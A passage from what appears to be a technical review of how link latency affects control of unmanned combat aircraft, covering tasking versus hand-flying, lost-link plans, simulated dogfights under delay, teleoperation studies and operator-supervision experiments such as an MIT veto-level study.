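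The operator's decision time belongs in the ratio too. An operator who needs 10 s to read the display and tap an order is too slow for the close intercept, which allows only 3 s, even with a perfect link. Tasking doesn't make the operator faster, but it works when the aircraft can handle the close stages by itself under an earlier order. The US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR, 2026) describes a Navy demonstration of this kind, in which a simulated F/A-18 ordered two real target drones to defend patrol locations. When simulated enemy aircraft moved in, the drones responded under that order.

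Orders to stop tolerate less delay than routine orders. A patrol order may stay valid for 20 minutes, but if an airliner strays into the area, an order to turn away may be useful for only a few seconds. Requests for permission are also sensitive to delay. Aerospace America reports that in Eglin's tests the autonomous software had to ask permission before each simulated shot, so the full delay used up part of the time in which the shot was possible. An estimate based only on routine orders will therefore overstate how well tasking copes with a slow link.

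### What is known on board and what the operator knows

A second argument for tasking would hold to some extent even without link delay. Data about fuel, engine health, damage and the aircraft's own radar tracks is available on board first. The operator receives only the part that fits through the link, and receives it later. An operator who steers in detail therefore makes decisions with worse data than the onboard software has.

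The operator may know things that no sensor on the aircraft can detect. Headquarters may have cancelled the strike that the patrol was protecting, or changed the rules for deciding which aircraft count as hostile. Another formation may be about to cross the area. Such information usually stays useful for minutes or hours, so a one-second delay hardly reduces its value. It therefore makes sense for the operator to decide what the aircraft should achieve and for the software to decide how to fly.

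That division is less clear in practice. Other aircraft can send their radar tracks directly to the CCA, and an F-22 flying nearby may have the better view of a target. The operator's knowledge can also get lost in a handover. Jensen expects that potentially dozens of people will interact with one CCA in a day, and each needs to know what the previous one intended. Knowing more also helps only if the operator has attention to spare, and Lt. Gen. Cropsey said that the mental load is already overwhelming operators in real time (Trevithick).

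### What has to stay on board

Some functions can't wait for a message under any control scheme. The clearest example is keeping the aircraft stable, for the reasons control theory gives, and another is avoiding the ground. A jet diving at 20 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 85 m of height every second. Pulling out at 5 g takes roughly another 100 m, so a one-second delay nearly doubles the height the jet needs to recover.

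The aircraft must also keep clear of crewed aircraft by itself. If two jets 150 metres apart drift together at 30 metres per second, they meet in five seconds, which leaves a remote operator little time to notice and react. Jensen gave the example of a strike with 150 aircraft, in which every pilot has to trust that a CCA will stay in its assigned block of airspace. He also wants CCAs to stay out of everyone else's blocks on the way home. In the 2021 Skyborg tests, the software flew in the same airspace as up to four crewed fighters.

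Lost-link behaviour has to be stored on board because the aircraft can't receive instructions without a link. An onboard timer restarts whenever a valid message arrives, and if it passes a set limit, the aircraft begins its pre-set plan. Brief outages will interrupt the mission if the limit is too short, but if it is too long, the aircraft will continue unsupervised on an order that the operator may be trying to cancel.

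Older aircraft have crude plans for a lost link. A remotely piloted aircraft may fly a triangular pattern until its fuel runs low and then return to base, according to a Mitchell Institute article on autonomy in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore take such an aircraft out of the fight without firing at it. Mission autonomy lets the aircraft finish its task instead, but the task may no longer be wanted. An end time on every order limits that risk and lets the aircraft discard an old order that was stuck in a relay and arrives when the link comes back.

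### Waiting for the pilot in a collision encounter

Most designs fix the division between onboard and remote control. The collision-avoidance system that Tabassum and Bai simulated adjusts it during each encounter, using something close to the ratio above to compare how long the aircraft can safely wait with how long the pilot's command is likely to take.

The waiting times ranged from 1 to 40 s, mostly between 5 and 10 s, and were shorter when the two aircraft met head-on than when one overtook the other. If the waiting time on the map was at least 4 s and the software predicted no loss of safe separation, the aircraft held its course and left control with the pilot. Otherwise the onboard system took over. When a late command arrived, the software checked whether the command was still safe. If it wasn't, the software looked for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a steeper climb,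 then in the opposite direction in the same plane. If neither was available, it took any safe manoeuvre.

Each simulated encounter lasted four minutes. In one comparison, latency varied at random around 5 s. Without the waiting rule, the simulation handed control to the onboard system about 87,000 times because no pilot command was available. The rule cut this to about 10,000. The software had to alter about 7 per cent of the pilot commands that arrived. Across the tests, 84 per cent of the altered commands kept the pilot's chosen direction, and the rest kept only the plane of manoeuvre.

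The waiting rule reduced safety slightly. The system avoided near mid-air collisions, but aircraft are also supposed to stay "well clear" of each other, a much larger margin of about 1,200 m horizontally and 120 m vertically, combined with a limit on the time to closest approach. With random latency, the waiting rule led to the fewest encounters that broke this margin, but the share of flight spent inside it was about 19 per cent higher than without the rule, so the breaches must have lasted longer on average. They were mild, with a worst severity score of 3.79 on a scale where 10 counts as significant.

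Tabassum and Bai also class the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale, but that label deserves little weight because they divided the share of flight spent in breach by the total hours simulated. A longer simulation would therefore make the same system look safer.

The study used a software model of pilots, based on earlier experiments, so it provides good evidence that the logic works but little evidence of how real pilots would react to a computer altering their commands. The unmanned aircraft also flew at only 55 metres per second, and the map covered distances up to 1,500 m along each horizontal axis. Two fighters closing head-on at 1,000 knots cover 1,500 m in less than three seconds. At that range, the 4 s rule would never let the aircraft wait, and the onboard system would make every decision.

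### How tasking can fail

The longer an order stays valid, the longer it does harm if it is wrong. A pilot usually corrects a mistaken stick movement within a second or two, but a patrol in the wrong place may continue for 20 minutes. The same is true of a forged order, and the panel that Aerospace America covered named faked communications as one of the new problems.

The most common mistake may be that the operator and the software interpret a task differently. "Defend this area" could mean staying inside it or meeting the enemy well outside. The Mitchell Institute article warns that software of this kind may choose how and in what order to do its tasks, and may leave some undone, behaviour it calls logical but not always predictable. An acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived, not that the software interpreted it as intended. The aircraft could send back its planned route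 before it acts, and the extra round trip would matter little when the order is valid for minutes, but the operator would then have to look at the route. After a two-against-two exercise, Eglin's testers recommended ways to display the software's intentions in the cockpit, so they evidently thought the display could be improved.

After the flight, someone has to find out why the software acted as it did. Jensen wants to question it through a large language model, as pilots question each other in a debrief. That would be convenient, but a fluent explanation can be wrong about the cause, so engineers would still need the recorded data to check it.

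Pre-set lost-link plans can go out of date in the same way as orders. A route home that was clear at take-off may cross a new air-defence zone an hour later, and once the link fails nobody can correct it. The operator therefore has to keep updating a plan that will probably never run, and people skip that kind of chore when busy. An operator who rarely acts may also be slow to notice a fault. If noticing takes 30 s, the 1 s of latency adds little to the total delay.

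### The case for keeping the stick

In 2002, Dougherty and colleagues found two methods in the literature for controlling unmanned combat aircraft, full autonomy and remote piloting, and objections to both. Full autonomy needed software with the judgement of an experienced combat pilot, and carried risks that the military had not accepted. Remote piloting suffered from latency, and an enemy could jam the link for a few seconds just as the operator aimed a weapon. Skyborg's flights in 2021 demonstrated a middle option, in which a person chose the task and software flew the aircraft. The Mitchell Institute article then proposed separate five-level ratings of autonomy for flying, the mission and teamwork. Since then, the debate has been more about which functions to automate than about whether to automate.

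There is still a good case for remote piloting. Low-orbit satellites cut the round trip to about 0.16 s in the earlier example, and partial automation keeps each input valid for longer. If the pilot sets a bank angle and a turn force that the aircraft then holds, an input might be good for 2 s instead of 0.3 s. The relative delay is then about 0.08 by low-orbit satellite and 0.3 by geostationary satellite. Besides predictive displays, Tabassum and Bai's review of earlier work lists force feedback through the stick, which helps operators avoid obstacles. The pilot also still chooses the manoeuvre, which matters a lot when the software's tactics are unproven.

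According to the Mitchell Institute article, moving pilots forward, within direct radio range, reduces lag, but an enemy may jam those links too and the pilots become valuable targets. The article also puts the staff needed to keep one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock at about 200 people. Jamming is the stronger objection to moving pilots forward, because lower latency does not help when the link is down. Links beyond line of sight are nevertheless improving, and the Air Force tried one with an MQ-20 at Edwards (Singsit, 2026, *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*).

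For an F-22 pilot with a CCA 50 km away, the main argument for tasking is workload, because the pilot already has an aircraft to fly. Jensen called the burden of managing other aircraft "quite high" even with tasking, and hand-flying one of them would be worse. Delay is a weak argument at that range, since a direct radio signal covers 50 km in less than a fifth of a millisecond and a well-designed link could be fast enough for hand-flying. Delay matters much more for a controller on the ground who depends on a satellite.

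Tyler Gavin, a chief engineer at Anduril, told the panel that the company had deliberately left out the usual box with a stick and throttle for flying its aircraft by hand. Because nobody can take over manually, flight autonomy has to bring the aircraft home if mission autonomy fails.

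## Simulator experiments on flying with delay

Control theory suggests that hand-flying over a slow link works badly. If so, little is lost by leaving out the stick and throttle. But a dogfight involves more than holding a bank angle against gusts, and pilots may adapt in ways that a simple model doesn't capture. In a simulator, researchers can vary only the delay and measure how much it worsens performance.

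### Fighter pilots against a computer

Thirtyacre (2021) gives the full account of his simulated dogfights in *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*. Over eight days in late 2020, 29 active-duty pilots of F-15s, F-16s, F-22s and F-35s each flew 12 one-against-one fights, 348 in all.

Each pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a stick and throttle. Software delayed every input by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 s before it reached the simulation. These are round-trip latencies, because the pilot saw no response until the full delay had passed. Each pilot flew with every delay from two starting positions, so Thirtyacre could compare each pilot's results with and without delay. He varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one delay.

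The high-speed fights began with the aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying at each other at 450 knots. This start favours a two-circle fight, in which both aircraft turn the same way after passing, each around its own circle, and the one that can sustain the faster turn gains on the other. The low-speed fights began with the aircraft side by side, 2,000 feet apart at 250 knots. This start favours a one-circle fight, in which the aircraft turn in opposite directions and the one that turns more tightly wins.

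Thirtyacre scored position, using the direction of each aircraft's nose relative to the other aircraft. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1. A pilot directly in front of the opponent's nose scored −1, and 0 meant that neither side had an advantage. Each fight's score was the average of three readings 15 seconds apart, because a single reading proved unreliable. One pilot's results were so far from the rest that Thirtyacre removed them, leaving 28 pilots:

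| Round-trip latency | Mean score, high-speed | Advantage lost | Mean score, low-speed | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.539 | – | 0.659 | – |
| 0.25 s | 0.491 | 9% | 0.616 | 7% |
| 0.5 s | 0.387 | 28% | 0.568 | 14% |
| 0.75 s | 0.314 | 42% | 0.453 | 31% |
| 1.0 s | 0.342 | 37% | 0.308 | 53% |
| 1.25 s | 0.133 | 75% | 0.189 | 71% |

At a delay of 1.25 s, the mean score fell by 0.406 in high-speed fights and 0.470 in low-speed fights. The pilots were still slightly ahead of the computer on average, but they had lost nearly three-quarters of their advantage.

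Thirtyacre found no statistically significant loss at 0.25 s, and the pilots often didn't notice the delay. The first significant loss came at 0.5 s in low-speed fights and at 0.75 s in high-speed fights. The data don't support his conclusion that delays up to 0.25 s did not affect combat success, because mean scores fell by about 0.045 at 0.25 s in both kinds of fight. He compared 15 pairs of delays and adjusted his tests to avoid false positives, which also made small real losses easier to miss. At 0.5 s, scores fell more in the high-speed fights than in the low-speed ones, but the high-speed scores varied too widely for the loss to be significant. A safer conclusion is that a delay of 0.25 s has little effect and that the loss becomes clear somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75 s.

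### The plateau, and what pilots did wrong

In the high-speed fights, scores changed little between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 s and then dropped sharply. Thirtyacre attributes this plateau to the geometry of the turn. A fighter pilot turns by rolling until the wings' lift points the right way and then pulling back on the stick. In a two-circle fight, the pilot can hold that direction and follow the opponent by pulling harder or more gently, so the delay is noticeable only when the pull changes. A one-circle fight requires the pilot to keep re-aiming the lift, and the delay affects every correction. Recordings of the fights fitted this explanation, but Thirtyacre did not test it separately. The scores also varied so much that part of the plateau may be due to chance.

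Thirtyacre recommends the two-circle fight whenever latency exceeds 0.25 s, but his scores only weakly support this advice. At 0.5 and 0.75 s, pilots lost more of their advantage in high-speed fights than in low-speed fights, and they lost clearly less only at 1.0 s. Up to 0.75 s, they also held significantly better positions in the low-speed fights. The comparison is confounded because the simulated aircraft could slow down abruptly, which gave its pilots an early lead in low-speed fights. Weapons could also change the advice altogether. Thirtyacre notes that if both sides have missiles that can hit targets far off the nose, a two-circle fight takes each aircraft through the other's firing zone several times.

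At short delays, pilots rolled past the lift direction they wanted or stopped short of it. At longer delays, they often pointed the lift the opposite way. From 0.75 s, speed also became a problem, because the link delayed the throttle and speed brakes as well. Pilots who were too fast turned too wide, and those who were too slow lacked the energy to finish a manoeuvre. Thirtyacre had the impression that pilots used to small stick movements coped better than those used to large ones, who tended to over-control. He did not measure this, but it fits the theory that strong corrections destabilise a delayed control loop.

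Before the main experiment, three expert pilots tried longer delays to help Thirtyacre set the maximum. At 1.5 s and above, they encountered severe oscillations that often ended in ground impact, so he set the maximum at 1.25 s.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Thirtyacre gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's, to imitate a future unmanned fighter. They pulled up to 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. They used this advantage to escape when delay put them in a poor position, so the drop in score due to delay is more informative than the score itself. Thirtyacre estimates that a latency of 1.25 s would lower the average score in an even high-speed match from about 0 to about −0.4 and probably lead to defeat. This assumes that delay lowers the score by the same amount in any aircraft. The drop could well be larger for a pilot without a better aircraft than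 the opponent's.

Thirtyacre's experiment also left out weapons and the sensors that aim them, so a good position score does not show that the pilot could have shot the opponent down. The score did not count distance, so a pilot 5 km behind the opponent could score as well as one within gun range. Keeping a gunsight on a target takes faster and finer corrections than staying behind it. That probably explains why a delay of 0.25 s looks almost harmless here, although in the crossover model it leaves a tight control loop barely stable. A missile that steers itself would demand less of the pilot than a gun.

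Three other features probably made delay look less harmful than it is. The computer opponent was sometimes predictable, and Thirtyacre expects larger losses against a better one. The pilot he excluded had lost sight of the opponent in several fights and sometimes hit the ground, and in real combat such failures would count. Most importantly, the experiment delayed only the controls, so the pilots saw the opponent's movements as they happened. Over a real link, the picture of the opponent is out of date when it arrives. Thirtyacre calls his results the best case for a given latency.

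Pilots who trained for weeks on a delayed link might lose much less performance than these averages suggest. The pilots tested had only ten minutes to get used to the simulator, and some adapted much faster than others. In low-speed fights with a 1.25 s delay, individual scores ranged from −0.469 to 0.668, and the best was above the average without delay.

### Comparison with satellite links

Thirtyacre's typical range for one-way satellite latency, 0.25 to 1.0 s, starts at the longest delay that caused no significant loss in his experiment. That could suggest that a good satellite link is fast enough for a dogfight. But the experiment's figures are for the round trip, and a one-way latency of 0.25 s means a round trip of at least 0.5 s. On the same basis, the example links from the earlier latency budget compare with the experiment as follows:

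| Link | Round-trip latency | Nearest result in the dogfights |
|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellite, example budget | 0.16 s | No significant loss at 0.25 s |
| Typical range, lower end | 0.5 s | 14 to 28% of the advantage lost |
| Geostationary satellite, example budget | 0.63 s | Between the losses at 0.5 s (14 to 28%) and 0.75 s (31 to 42%) |
| Typical range, upper end | 2.0 s | Severe oscillations and ground impacts |

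Ordinary satellite control therefore involves delays at which pilots lost much of their advantage or could not control the aircraft at all. The example budgets are also minimums, so real links would be slower. Thirtyacre reports that an experienced MQ-9 pilot estimated the longest delays from memory at 2.0 and 2.5 s, both longer than any delay in the main experiment.

A real link would also be worse than a simulated one with the same round-trip latency. When an opponent starts to turn, the picture takes one downlink delay to reach the pilot. The pilot's command then takes one uplink delay to reach the aircraft, and its effect takes another downlink delay to appear on the screen. Thirtyacre therefore counts three one-way delays before the pilot sees the result of responding to the opponent's move. With a one-way latency of 0.5 s, these delays add 1.5 s to the pilot's reaction time, whereas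 the same round-trip latency added only 1.0 s in the simulator.

A low-orbit link is an important exception. If the actual round-trip delay stays close to 0.16 s, even with encoding and peak network congestion, these results give little reason to rule out hand-flying because of average delay alone. They do not cover outages or jamming.

### The Navy's search for a breaking point

Long before these dogfights, the US Navy tried to find the point where operators lose control. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* describes trials at Patuxent River, Maryland, with simulated Predators and Pioneers. The article is undated, but the trials involved an early generation of unmanned aircraft, since the Pioneer, a small propeller-driven reconnaissance drone, left service long ago.

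The engineers connected real control-station hardware to the simulator and added delay during landing, one of the busiest phases of a flight. They wanted to find a delay limit that designers could use, because no published standard covered control delay in unmanned aircraft.

Operators crashed the simulated aircraft hundreds of times. David Lampe, a Pioneer operator, said that when the aircraft did not respond to an input, he would add more. "Then it all catches up and I overcorrect the other way," he said. The engineers tried to fly the tests themselves, failed and called in trained operators, so whether someone loses control evidently depends on skill as well as delay.

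The operators also stayed adapted to the delay after a session ended. A rule barred them from flying a real aircraft for 24 hours after using the simulator. Lampe once had to pull over on the drive home because everything seemed to happen faster. Thurling's pilots likewise flew poorly with a short delay just after flying with a long one. A remote pilot who switches between a direct radio link and a satellite link could have the same trouble, even if each delay is manageable on its own.

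Milliman wrote before the Navy had finished its analysis and gave no threshold. The account is useful evidence of how operators lose control, but it can't show how much delay a fighter pilot could tolerate.

### Robots and small drones

Experiments with ground robots are cheaper to run and can test smaller steps of delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. They delayed the commands by 0 to 0.5 s in steps of 0.1 s. As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down and strayed further from the path. Both effects first became significant between 0.2 and 0.3 s.

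Chen and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the drivers' brains, which changed significantly between delays of 0.1 and 0.2 s, in a pattern that other researchers have linked to heavier mental work. People may therefore work harder to compensate for a delay before their performance visibly worsens. If fighter pilots do the same, the scores at 0.25 s don't show the full effect of the delay, because a pilot who concentrates on steering has less attention for the rest of the fight.

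Neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between delays of 0.4 and 0.5 s, and Chen and colleagues suggest 0.4 s as the maximum allowable delay. That figure is much less certain than the threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 s, because the lack of a significant difference among only ten drivers is weak evidence that they had reached a limit.

Other ground-vehicle research found similar results at short delays. Thirtyacre cites a 2018 study by Gorsich and colleagues, who tested vehicles at more than 25 miles an hour and found no significant loss of performance among trained drivers at a delay of 0.2 s. As the delay rose towards 1 s, errors increased at an accelerating rate and drivers slowed down.

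An experiment with a small drone seems at first to contradict these results. In *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018), nine people steered a simulated four-rotor drone through 100 gates by tilting their heads. With latencies from 0.2 to 1.0 s, only completion time got significantly worse. The numbers of missed gates and collisions showed no clear trend, and participants improved markedly after their first session.

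The latency that Zhao and colleagues measured was the time the drone took to reach a commanded tilt of 10 degrees, not a link delay. The drone began to tilt at once, so the pilot saw an immediate response, and small tilts took less time than large ones. Participants learned to make smaller and slower head movements, which reduced the lag they experienced. Completion times were longer partly because a drone that tilts more slowly also accelerates more slowly, however well it is flown. The experiment shows that people can adapt to a sluggish vehicle, but it does not show that they could cope with a second without a visible response.

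Results that depend mainly on the human operator carry over best to fighters. Whatever vehicle they are controlling, people take time to notice an error and react to it, and they over-correct if they don't see a response. It is therefore encouraging that newly trained robot drivers and experienced fighter pilots both lost little performance at delays of 0.2 to 0.25 s. The exact agreement is probably a coincidence, since the tasks, the measures and the increments between tested delays all differed.

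The finding about vehicle speed applies much less well to air combat. The robot drivers slowed down to stay accurate, but a fighter pilot who slows down gives up energy and may lose the fight. At very low speeds, people can manage much longer delays. Thirtyacre cites a 2004 study by Bulich and colleagues in which operators of an undersea robot could still perform basic manoeuvres with a round-trip delay of 1.5 s, about the delay at which his own pilots hit the ground.

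The robot and drone pilots also followed fixed courses with no opponent. In a 1957 tracking experiment that Thirtyacre describes, Conklin found that delay did more harm when the target's path was more random, and an enemy pilot will try to be hard to predict. For both reasons, a ground-robot threshold is better treated as an optimistic guide for a dogfight than as a safe limit.

Results from small drones, by contrast, can make delay seem more harmful to remote piloting than it is. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, a 2025 software package for testing controllers, includes a simulated quadcopter that flew a circle under automatic control with a delay of 0.06 s but became unstable at 0.07 s. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) explains that small, agile aircraft are so sensitive to delay because they need faster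 control corrections. The 0.07 s limit applies to an automatic stabiliser, so it is weak evidence of how much delay a pilot can tolerate when the aircraft already stabilises itself, but it is another reason to keep the stabiliser on board.

### Newer tests and aids for the pilot

Some recent experiments on delay have replaced the operator with an automatic controller. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), such a controller steered a vehicle along a lane using delayed video, with 30 runs at each setting. Raising the command delay from about 0.01 s to roughly 0.1 s, with the video delay unchanged, made the vehicle less stable and caused more runs to end early. Command delay therefore matters separately from video delay. A fixed controller makes that comparison cleaner, but unlike a person, it can't learn to anticipate the delay or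 steer more gently.

*Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether off-the-shelf video models can serve as predictive displays by generating the current view from delayed video. Such models could in principle predict the movement of other objects as well as the operator's own vehicle. In air combat, however, a realistic picture that shows the opponent in the wrong place could be worse than a delayed picture that the pilot knows is delayed. The study is a benchmark of video models, so it doesn't show whether a pilot would fly better with one.

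The most direct remedies for the dogfight errors are still a predictive display for the lift direction and automatic airspeed control, both of which Thirtyacre proposed in 2022 but did not include in his experiment. The display may not help, since a prediction did not improve tracking in Thurling's flights. Automatic airspeed control seems more likely to help, because onboard software can measure speed without waiting for the link.

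### Where the thresholds lie

The experiments used different definitions of failure, so their thresholds can differ without contradicting one another. All the figures below are round-trip latencies except those for the robot, where Chen and colleagues delayed only the commands:

| Task | Little or no measurable loss | Clear loss | Control breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground robot | Up to 0.2 s | 0.3 s | Not reached at 0.5 s |
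| Simulated dogfight, low-speed | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Simulated dogfight, high-speed | 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 1.5 s |
| Holding pitch in a real small aircraft | Not established | Above about 0.3 s | About 0.37 s |

The last row comes from Thurling. Without a predictive display, his pilots' ratings put the aircraft at Level 2 (adequate, but with extra work) when the total delay was between about 0.2 and 0.3 s. Above that, the ratings fell to Level 3 (inadequate for the mission). The oscillations appeared at about 0.37 s, a much shorter delay than in the dogfights, probably because the pilots had to follow a moving target precisely in gusty air.

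A round-trip delay of about 0.25 s is therefore a reasonable design target for hand-flying, though it does not guarantee safety. The evidence that performance suffers once the delay reaches 0.5 to 0.75 s is much stronger, because it comes from experienced pilots and the losses were large. The evidence for a breaking point near 1.5 s comes from three pilots in one simulator, and a less capable aircraft or a more precise task would probably lower that point.

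All these figures may be lower in real flight. Thurling's simulator tests had suggested a limit of at least 0.50 s, about a third higher than the limit he found in the air. If the dogfight results shrank in the same proportion, control would break down at about 1.1 s instead of 1.5 s, and the 0.25 s target would fall to about 0.19 s. One small aircraft is a weak basis for such a correction. A low-orbit link at 0.16 s would narrowly meet even the lower target, but a geostationary link could not meet either, because its radio path alone takes 0.48 s.

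## Experiments on what supervisors notice and miss

Under high-level tasking, the operator's main job is to notice when an aircraft needs a new order, which can take far longer than delivering a message over a datalink. In one experiment with four simulated aircraft, aircraft spent more than four minutes of an average half-hour session waiting because of problems the operator had apparently missed.

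### Why the picture is incomplete

A ground controller can't feel the aircraft shake, hear the engine change or see movement in peripheral vision. Missing these cues impairs perception, the first level of situational awareness. Thurling's pilots could not feel the gusts that upset their tracking, but he did not compare them with pilots on board, so his results can't separate the effect of missing motion from that of delay.

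A narrow camera view also makes it harder for operators to see what is around them. A camera with a 30-degree field of view shows a twelfth of the horizon, so if the operator needs five seconds to examine each view, a full look around takes a minute, which is far too slow in a fight. Even with a virtual-reality headset instead of a fixed camera, one of Thirtyacre's pilots repeatedly lost sight of the opponent.

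Old tracks make perception inaccurate and prediction worse. If a track is five seconds old, a target flying at 250 metres per second has flown 1.25 km since the position on the map was measured, and it may have turned. The closest measurement of this effect is the laser-pointing simulation by Dougherty and colleagues, which showed it for ground vehicles.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an evaluation by Emilie Roth and colleagues of a display for supervising teams of drones. People could understand the computer's plans but not the reasons behind them, so they couldn't judge how good a plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it.

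Someone who supervises aircraft on a map needs motion and sound less than someone who flies by hand. Most experiments on supervision use a map, so they are better evidence about attention and understanding than about the loss of these sensory cues.

### One operator and four aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues also ran their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, for an average of 120 hours. None had worked as a drone operator.

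The aircraft followed their routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plan when targets or threats changed, make sure that each aircraft armed and fired within a 30-second window, and answer questions from a simulated superior. Each session had 19 targets in 30 minutes. Everyone did a quieter session with 7 changes to the plan and a busier one with 13, after 90 to 120 minutes of training. Three people worked at each level of decision support:

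| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also marked periods of likely overload and suggested delaying targets |
| Veto | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds |

In the busier session, operators at the veto level scored significantly higher than those at the active level. Scores at the manual and passive levels did not differ significantly from those at the veto level. In the quieter session, operators performed about equally at all four levels. Aircraft spent the least time waiting when operators worked at the veto level. Operators at that level also understood the current situation best, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

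The poor result at the active level was surprising because earlier research had favoured systems that advise and leave the decision to a person. The warnings drew operators' attention to problems many minutes ahead. Operators kept asking for delays and tried to perfect the whole schedule while aircraft needed immediate help. Many stopped looking at the map and sent aircraft straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire at a target on the timeline while the aircraft was circling a different one.

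Overloaded operators reacted in two ways. One gave up on an aircraft and left it circling for more than seven minutes. That aircraft missed its three remaining targets, but the operator kept two of the others on plan. Another operator tried to keep all four going and took almost five minutes to notice that one had stopped. Meanwhile, a second aircraft flew through a threat area and two others missed targets. Performance recovered once this operator gave up trying to hit targets with the first aircraft. A control system could therefore help more by letting an overloaded operator send one aircraft home with a single order than by offering more advice.

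### Wrong strikes under the veto system

The evidence is weak for the claim in the MIT report's summary that the veto level led to more strikes on friendly targets. The experiment counted strikes on targets that headquarters had already removed from the plan. Headquarters announced each removal with a red message and a sound. There were eight such strikes in 24 sessions, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.878). The manual level, where operators fired every weapon themselves, had the most of these strikes. The veto level had more than the passive and active levels but no others. Each level had three people, so one inattentive person could have produced this pattern.

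Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency at the veto level, where operators left firing to the computer and did not check it closely enough. This is plausible because an inattentive operator misses a target if the computer waits for an order, but lets the weapon fire if the computer waits for a veto.

The operators' behaviour fits this explanation only partly. At the veto level they correctly cancelled 13 attacks, but they used the veto button for only five. For the other eight they deleted the target from the plan, which took more steps but did not require acting within a 30-second countdown. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation well. There were nominally 15 targets to cancel at this level, so the evidence against the veto system is probably only about two wrong strikes.

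Mitchell and colleagues also summarise two studies by Heath Ruff and colleagues, who compared a system that acts unless the operator vetoes it in time with one that waits for approval. In the first study, people performed best and had the best awareness when the system waited for approval. In the second, the two systems gave similar results, but shorter veto periods raised workload and worsened performance. Participants also tended to carry out the computer's proposal themselves before the countdown ended, in effect using the veto system as an approval system, except that it would still act if they were busy elsewhere.

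A longer veto period helps the operator but may be impractical in air combat. Two fighters closing at 1,000 knots cover about 8 nautical miles in 30 seconds, by which time the chance to shoot may have passed.

### Stepping back in after watching

A supervisor who has been watching passively has to notice a problem, work out what is happening and decide what to do before sending an order. Mitchell and colleagues list slower diagnosis of failures and harder manual takeover among the known costs of too much automation. Their experiment did not time a takeover from start to finish, but it did measure how long aircraft waited and why:

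| Reason for waiting | Average per 30-minute session |
|---|---|
| Operator had apparently not noticed the problem | 264 s |
| Operator was working on it | 82 s |
| Operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 s |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89).

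Both findings need some caution. The researchers attributed waiting to lost awareness if the operator was not visibly working on any aircraft, but the operator might have been reading or thinking. Missing a target both added 30 seconds of waiting and lowered the score, so part of the correlation comes from the scoring rules. Even so, the waits attributed to lost awareness were so long that they probably reflect a real failure to notice.

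The time operators need to regain situational awareness is harder to measure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, analysed the same experiment and called this step cognitive reorientation. Their software recorded when an operator selected an aircraft but could not detect when the operator understood its situation.

Automation may not free as much attention for this step as designers expect. Operators at the veto level answered their superior's questions about as slowly as those at the manual level, although the computer did all the arming and firing. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto-level operators had to work harder to stay mentally involved.

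### Workload in the cockpit

An airborne controller also has to fly an aircraft. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, estimated the combined workload with a computer model. The model divides a mission into small tasks, such as flying the aircraft, choosing an order or sending it. Each task has a duration, drawn at random from a realistic range, and is rated for its demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech, touch, and fine and large movements. The workload at any moment is the sum of the ratings of all the tasks under way.

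Suppose steering has a workload rating of 5 for sight and 3 for fine movement, and answering a radio call has a rating of 4 for hearing and 3 for speech. If a pilot answers a call while steering, total workload rises from 8 to 15 as soon as the call arrives. A model that only averaged workload over the mission would not show this jump.

Andrews found that the pilot's workload peaked during heavy communications, and that communication might suffer or be delayed during air-to-air engagements. This is awkward for CCAs, which are most likely to need a new order during a fight. In the model, however, one pilot could fly a fighter and command up to three unmanned aircraft against four enemies with an acceptable workload. The pilot used a mix of steering commands, pilot-directed engagements and automated battle management.

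Andrews also describes a 2011 study in which Schneider and McGrogan used the same software to model one pilot controlling several Predators. Workload was low with one or two aircraft in calm conditions. It rose quickly with three or more, and became unmanageable in fast-changing operations. The models can both be right, because the Predator is less automated than the aircraft in Andrews's model.

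Such models help designers compare designs before anyone builds them, but they estimate how busy a pilot is and don't show what the pilot overlooks. In the MIT experiment, operators at the active level had time to look at the map but looked at the timeline instead. A workload model could predict their mistakes only if it also predicted that choice.

### Non-pilots and an AI pilot

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, studies a setup in which the person on board has a mission to run but cannot fly the aircraft. It analysed data from 27 people, only one of whom had a pilot's licence. They sat in the simulated cabin of a surveillance aircraft and searched for enemy ships while an AI pilot flew. Each person completed eight scenarios, with either 10 ships moving at 5 knots or 20 ships at 15 knots.

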